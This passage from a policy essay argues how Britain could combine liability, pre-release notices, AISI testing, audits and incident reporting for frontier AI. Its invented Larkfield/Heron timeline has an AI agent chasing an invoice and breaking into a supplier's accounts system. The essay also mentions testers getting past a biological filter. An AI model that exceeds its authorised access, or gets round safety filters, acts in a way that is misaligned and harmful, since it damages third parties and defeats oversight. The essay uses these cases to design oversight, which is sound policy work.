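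This correction is fair for harms in the billions, but some possible harms are much larger. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt any developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Courts also undervalue deaths. British officials value preventing one death at roughly £2 million when deciding whether to improve a dangerous road. The fixed bereavement award in England and Wales, set in 2020, was £15,120, although dependants can also claim for lost income. Even a rich developer that lost every lawsuit might therefore pay for only part of the harm.

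A proposal described by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not pay for. If a developer with £5 billion caused £50 billion of damage, it would pay what it had and its rivals would share the other £45 billion. This would give rivals a strong reason to object to a reckless launch, but it could also bankrupt a careful company for another's mistake.

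### Why the two methods work better together

Shavell also built a mathematical model of the choice, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983). A company spends *x* on safety, which lowers the chance *p(x)* of an accident that would do harm *h*. Society wants the company to minimise the total cost of safety and accidents:

**x + p(x) × h**

But the company has assets *y* and faces a probability *q* of a lawsuit, so it minimises its own costs instead:

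**x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and y)**

Whenever *q* is below 100% or the harm exceeds the company's assets, the company spends too little on safety. A regulator can correct this by setting a minimum. But because it can't see how much harm each company might do, it has to set the same minimum for all of them, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous.

If companies have to meet the minimum and also face liability, those that could do the most harm have a reason to exceed it. The regulator can then set a lower minimum and spare the safer companies some expense. In Shavell's numerical example, companies could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best minimum without liability is $86.12 of safety spending. With liability, the best minimum depends on how well liability works:

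| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Best minimum spending |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 |

In the last row liability is so weak that no company spends more than the minimum, and adding liability to the rule achieves nothing.

Later papers reached similar conclusions for different reasons. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) showed that negligence law alone works badly under uncertainty, and that adding a safety standard can correct this, even if the standard is lower than a regulator would set without liability. *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation* (D'Antoni and Tabbach, 2019) found that negligence law alone is also inefficient when victims receive only partial compensation, as after a death.

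These results suggest that a UK law should rely on testing and the power to stop a release where a catastrophe is possible, and rely more on liability for ordinary accidents.

Van der Merwe and his co-authors give liability a secondary role, partly to fill the gap until regulation exists. Gabriel Weil replied that liability should take the leading role because it addresses the central problem of developers creating risks that other people bear. He has also proposed punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that developers pay for the risk before a catastrophe could bankrupt them. This would require a change in English law, because English courts award punitive damages only in narrow circumstances.

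### How an incident tests a notice

A developer's notice before release contains predictions, such as how often a filter will fail. Incidents after release show whether those predictions were right, provided the notice is specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, incidents could disprove a prediction of "fewer than one unauthorised intrusion per million tasks", whereas "heavily tested for safety" is consistent with almost any accident.

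Suppose customers run five million tasks in the first month and the developer finds 14 intrusions, when the prediction allowed for about five. If the prediction were correct, the chance of 14 or more intrusions would be less than one in a thousand, so the regulator should require a new notice and an audit of the original tests. A single intrusion would be consistent with the prediction, so an audit would probably waste money, though the victim would still need help. The law should therefore require a new review when a prediction fails, rather than after every incident.

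Officials can also use incident reports to improve the rules for everyone. If many serious incidents involve models trained with less computing power than the law's threshold, ministers may need to lower it. But those models may be involved in many incidents only because people use them far more, so officials would have to compare the number of incidents with the amount of use. When an agent causes harm in a situation that no test covered, AISI can add that situation to its tests.

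Medicines regulation has worked like this for decades. In 1964, after thalidomide, Britain introduced the Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors report suspected side effects. The regulator can use these reports to change a drug's warnings or withdraw it, and companies and officials learn what to look for in later trials. Brookings sees a similar feedback loop in the regular updates and incident reports that California's SB 53 requires.

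### An illustration: one model from training to re-audit

The following example, including the developer Larkfield and its model Heron, is invented. It assumes the UK has a frontier AI regulator, a standstill of 20 working days and a legal right of access for AISI.

| Date | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January 2029 | Larkfield sends a short notice of its training plans | The regulator records it, with no waiting period |
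| 18 May | Larkfield gives notice that its staff began using Heron to write company software on 14 May | The regulator asks how Larkfield contains the model |
| 4 June | Larkfield files a full notice, predicting that Heron will break into a hardened test network in fewer than 10% of attempts | The regulator accepts it on 6 June, which starts the standstill |
| 7–27 June | Heron succeeds in 3 of 100 attempts, but sometimes uses passwords it finds by chance | AISI |
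| 3 July | Larkfield may sell agents built on Heron only to customers whose identity it has checked, and must review their logs every week | The regulator sets these conditions for six months |
| 5 July | Heron goes on sale | Larkfield |
| 1 October | An update lets agents work overnight with live internet access. Larkfield calls it minor, because Heron succeeded in only 8% of its own tests | The regulator reads the short form and does not object |
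| 17 October | An agent chasing an unpaid invoice breaks into a supplier's accounts system, and a monitor raises an alert | Larkfield |
| 19–22 October | Staff read the alert on the 19th, report the intrusion and withdraw the update on the 20th, and send a full report on the 22nd | The regulator passes the details to AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre |
| 5–16 November | With the update, Heron succeeds in 31 of 100 attempts | AISI |
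| 19 November–17 December | An audit finds that Larkfield's own tests stopped after two hours, although customers' agents ran all night | An auditor from the regulator's panel |
| 3 January 2030 | The conditions on sales continue for another six months | The regulator |
| 7 January | Larkfield files a full notice for the update, with new safeguards and longer tests | The regulator accepts it on 9 January, and AISI tests the update again |
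| 7 February | The update returns, a day after the second standstill ends | Larkfield |

The regime did not prevent the intrusion at the supplier. The regulator made the mistake on 1 October, when it accepted Larkfield's description of the update. Requiring a full notice for every new tool would have prevented this mistake, but would also have delayed many harmless updates. After the audit, the regulator could adopt a narrower rule that agents need new tests before they work overnight with internet access. It could also ask other developers whether their own tests stopped too early.

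Without the June notice, Larkfield could have claimed in November that 31% was about what it had always expected. The update was off the market for 110 days, which is a serious consequence for a mistake in testing. Larkfield could have shortened the delay by preparing its new notice while the auditor was still working.

### Which failures each duty would catch

| Failure | Notice before release | AISI's tests | Audit | Incident report | What none of them would catch |
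|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer knows about a danger before release | Yes, if the developer is honest | Often, if AISI tests for that danger | Perhaps, from internal records | Only after harm or a near miss | A danger that staff hide and outsiders don't think to test |
| The danger appears after release | No, though an update may need a new one | Only if AISI tests again | Perhaps, at the next review | Yes, if someone notices | Harm that nobody connects with the model |
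| A model causes harm during internal testing | Early notice shows only that the model exists | Usually too late | May find weak containment beforehand | Yes, if the law covers unreleased models | An intrusion that nobody detects |
| A thief steals the weights | Describes the security, but may be wrong | No | May find the weakness first | Yes, if theft counts as an incident | What the thief does with the copy |
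| A developer releases dangerous open weights | Yes, if the developer has to wait | Yes, if AISI tests without safeguards | Little help after the upload | Only after someone uses the model | A foreign release that ignores UK law |

The definition of an incident matters because incidents can begin during internal testing. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the Hugging Face attack to argue for better rules on sharing information. That attack began in an evaluation of OpenAI's models, so pre-release notice would not have prevented it, though containment standards and audits might have.

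Some harms fall outside the table because they have no single victim or date. Van der Merwe and colleagues mention election interference and damage to the information environment, which rarely cause injuries that a court can compensate. An incident form with boxes for deaths, intrusions and financial losses would miss these too. The regulator would need research on how people use models as well as reports from companies.

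### One file for several regulators

A developer that sells a model in Britain, the EU, California, New York and Illinois has to describe it to five governments, each of which asks for slightly different information at a different time. Within Britain, an incident could involve several regulators. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) counted at least 13 with responsibilities related to AI. If an agent broke into a hospital's computer systems and copied patient records, the hospital might have to tell its cybersecurity regulator and the Information Commissioner's Office, while the developer reported to the AI regulator.

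Drug companies once had the same problem. In 2000, regulators and companies from Europe, Japan and the US agreed on a common format for applications to sell a new medicine. Four of its five parts are the same everywhere, and the other contains regional forms and labels. The regulators still make their own decisions and sometimes disagree.

A developer could prepare a frontier AI file with a common core, covering the model's identity, test results, safeguards and known limitations, and a short annex for each government. The developer would complete the core for whichever deadline came first and send a numbered update when the next one fell due. A British notice filed 20 working days before launch could then serve as the first draft of the EU's Model Report. For incidents, one online form could send each authority only the parts it is entitled to see.

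This would be easier if developers already ran the same tests everywhere. Brookings expects companies to follow the same safety practices in every US state. According to SCL, the Commons committee wants ministers to include cooperation on safety assessments and incident reporting in their goals for Britain's G20 presidency. The presidency would be a natural opportunity to negotiate a common file, but Britain should not wait for one. It could publish its own form in a format that other governments can reuse, and change the annex by regulation.

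Sharing a file also creates more places it can leak from, so the file should not include instructions for exploiting a weakness. Officials who receive a file from another country should need that country's permission to pass it on. Within Britain, legal gateways could let regulators exchange information directly. Computer Weekly reported that Elizabeth Denham, a former information commissioner, told parliamentarians that such gateways, together with compulsory audits, would prevent large technology companies from "running one regulator against another".

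### Candid notices as evidence in court

Suppose a developer writes in its notice that testers got past a biological filter in 12 of 200 attempts. A year later, someone bypasses the filter and causes harm. The victims' lawyer would want to show the notice to a judge, because negligence depends partly on whether the developer could have foreseen the harm. Ritchie warns that AISI could create the same problem by telling a company about a new risk, because the company can then no longer claim ignorance. Under a voluntary system, a cautious lawyer might advise the company not to ask AISI for testing.

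A legal duty to admit testers would stop a developer from refusing them, but the developer could still write vague answers. Parliament could encourage candour by barring any use of notices in court. However, this would also let a developer tell the regulator about a danger, ignore it, and then hide the best evidence from the people it harmed.

Aviation offers a better compromise. In 2014 the Court of Appeal let the family of a passenger who died in a light aircraft use the official accident report in a negligence claim against the pilot, although the investigators had not written it to assign blame. After a display jet crash at Shoreham killed 11 people, the High Court in 2016 let the police have cockpit film but not the pilot's statements to investigators.

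An AI law could make a similar distinction. Test results and computer logs, which exist whether or not anyone is candid, would be available to a court in the usual way. An engineer's voluntary explanation of a near miss would have much stronger protection. The law should also make it riskier to leave something out than to disclose it, for example by letting a court treat a missing test result as evidence against the developer. A company that reported and repaired a weakness would then be in a better position than one that said nothing.

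### Clearance as a defence

A developer that has passed the government's tests will cite this in its defence if someone sues it. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that US courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. The Supreme Court has made exceptions. For example, it decided that federal approval generally blocks state injury claims over certain medical devices, though not claims over the warnings on a branded drug.

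Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, give the best economic argument for some protection from liability. Courts make mistakes, so even a careful company may lose a lawsuit, and fear of this can discourage it from releasing a useful product. A regulator can reduce that fear by checking the product beforehand. If the regulator never clears an unsafe product, clearance should remove liability completely. If it sometimes does, clearance should still remove liability when even an unsafe product would benefit society without extra precautions, but otherwise should only reduce the damages. They suggest that full protection might suit vaccines but not aeroplanes.

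For frontier AI, a regulator's clearance seems to justify reduced damages at most. Suppose 90 out of 100 models are safe, and the regulator clears all of them but also clears 2 of the 10 unsafe ones. Full immunity would reassure the 90 careful developers, but the developers of the two unsafe models would no longer have any financial reason to fix problems the regulator had missed. In Shavell's terms, immunity cuts the chance of paying to zero, which leaves only the official standard to prevent harm. No regulator can be confident enough after a few weeks of testing to justify relying on that standard alone.

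Some proposals use legal protection as a reward. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect developers that join a certification scheme from injury claims over their customers' misuse. Those developers would still be liable under other statutes and for harm from their own use of a model. A weaker version would presume that a certified developer had acted properly, but let a victim prove otherwise. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also proposes reduced liability for responsible developers, but notes that lawsuits can't prevent every harm because they come after the harm has occurred.

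Developers would have to obey a UK law, so it would not need to reward compliance as a voluntary scheme might. The Act should say that a court may consider compliance but does not have to accept it as proof of reasonable care. It should also say that the end of a standstill does not mean the regulator has approved the model, since the regulator may not have examined it. A developer that gave false information should get no benefit from having filed a notice.

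### Regulators who defend models they cleared

A regulator that allowed a model to be released may be slow to admit that it was wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. After one crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, the agency's analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. China, Britain and the EU grounded the aircraft before the US did.

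The agency may have believed that its warning to pilots was enough, but it was also judging its own earlier decision. A frontier AI regulator would have the same conflict of interest when investigating a model it had reviewed, and so would AISI if its tests had missed the danger. Someone who took no part in the original review should therefore lead the investigation of any serious incident. For the worst cases, Parliament could set up a separate body like Britain's air accident investigators, who are independent of the Civil Aviation Authority and publish recommendations to it.

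Courts provide another check, because a judge has no reason to protect the regulator's reputation. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that companies may find it harder to influence many courts than a single agency. This is another reason why a regulator's clearance of a model should not bar lawsuits.

### Should Britain start with reporting alone?

The case for starting with incident reporting is that Parliament could act quickly and learn what else it needs. Reporting costs little, does not delay launches and gives foreign developers little reason to leave. Ministers are already adding some AI incidents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Governments face what Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early may entrench bad rules while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. A year or two of reports might show that most incidents come from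 badly supervised agents, and Parliament would then regret building a large system to examine chatbots.

California did not start with incident reports alone, though its experience is often used to support this approach. Its "trust but verify" approach came from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and SB 53 also makes developers publish safety frameworks and describe new models at release. But SB 53 does not focus on liability and limits financial penalties to $1 million, whereas its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, would have made developers liable for some harms, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*.

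Reports are also much less useful without notices. If the regulator hears about six intrusions, it can't tell whether six is alarming unless it knows which models exist, what their developers predicted and roughly how much people use them. And reports can't help with a danger that becomes irreversible on the first day, such as the release of open weights that make it easier to build a biological weapon.

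ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a government that learns of an imminent catastrophe needs legal authority to respond quickly. Under a law that only required reporting, a British minister who received a warning like this might have to spend crucial days looking for a power in some other Act. That authority may be needed soon. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, expects a "large, large number of hacking incidents" in 2027, according to IBTimes UK.

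The argument for gathering evidence first is still a good reason to delay the most expensive duties. Britain could begin with short notices, incident reports, and an emergency power to hold a release or suspend a service. Until a regulator exists, ministers could, on AISI's advice, ask the High Court for an emergency order. AISI's right of access and the standstill could follow within a year, and full audits a year later, once there are standards and enough auditors.

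If the duties are introduced in stages, the later ones may never take effect. In 2017 Parliament passed a law requiring pornography websites to check their users' ages. Ministers never brought those rules into force, and dropped them in 2019. Similar checks became compulsory only in July 2025, under a different Act. A frontier AI law should therefore include the starting date for each duty, so that ministers would have to ask Parliament to postpone one.
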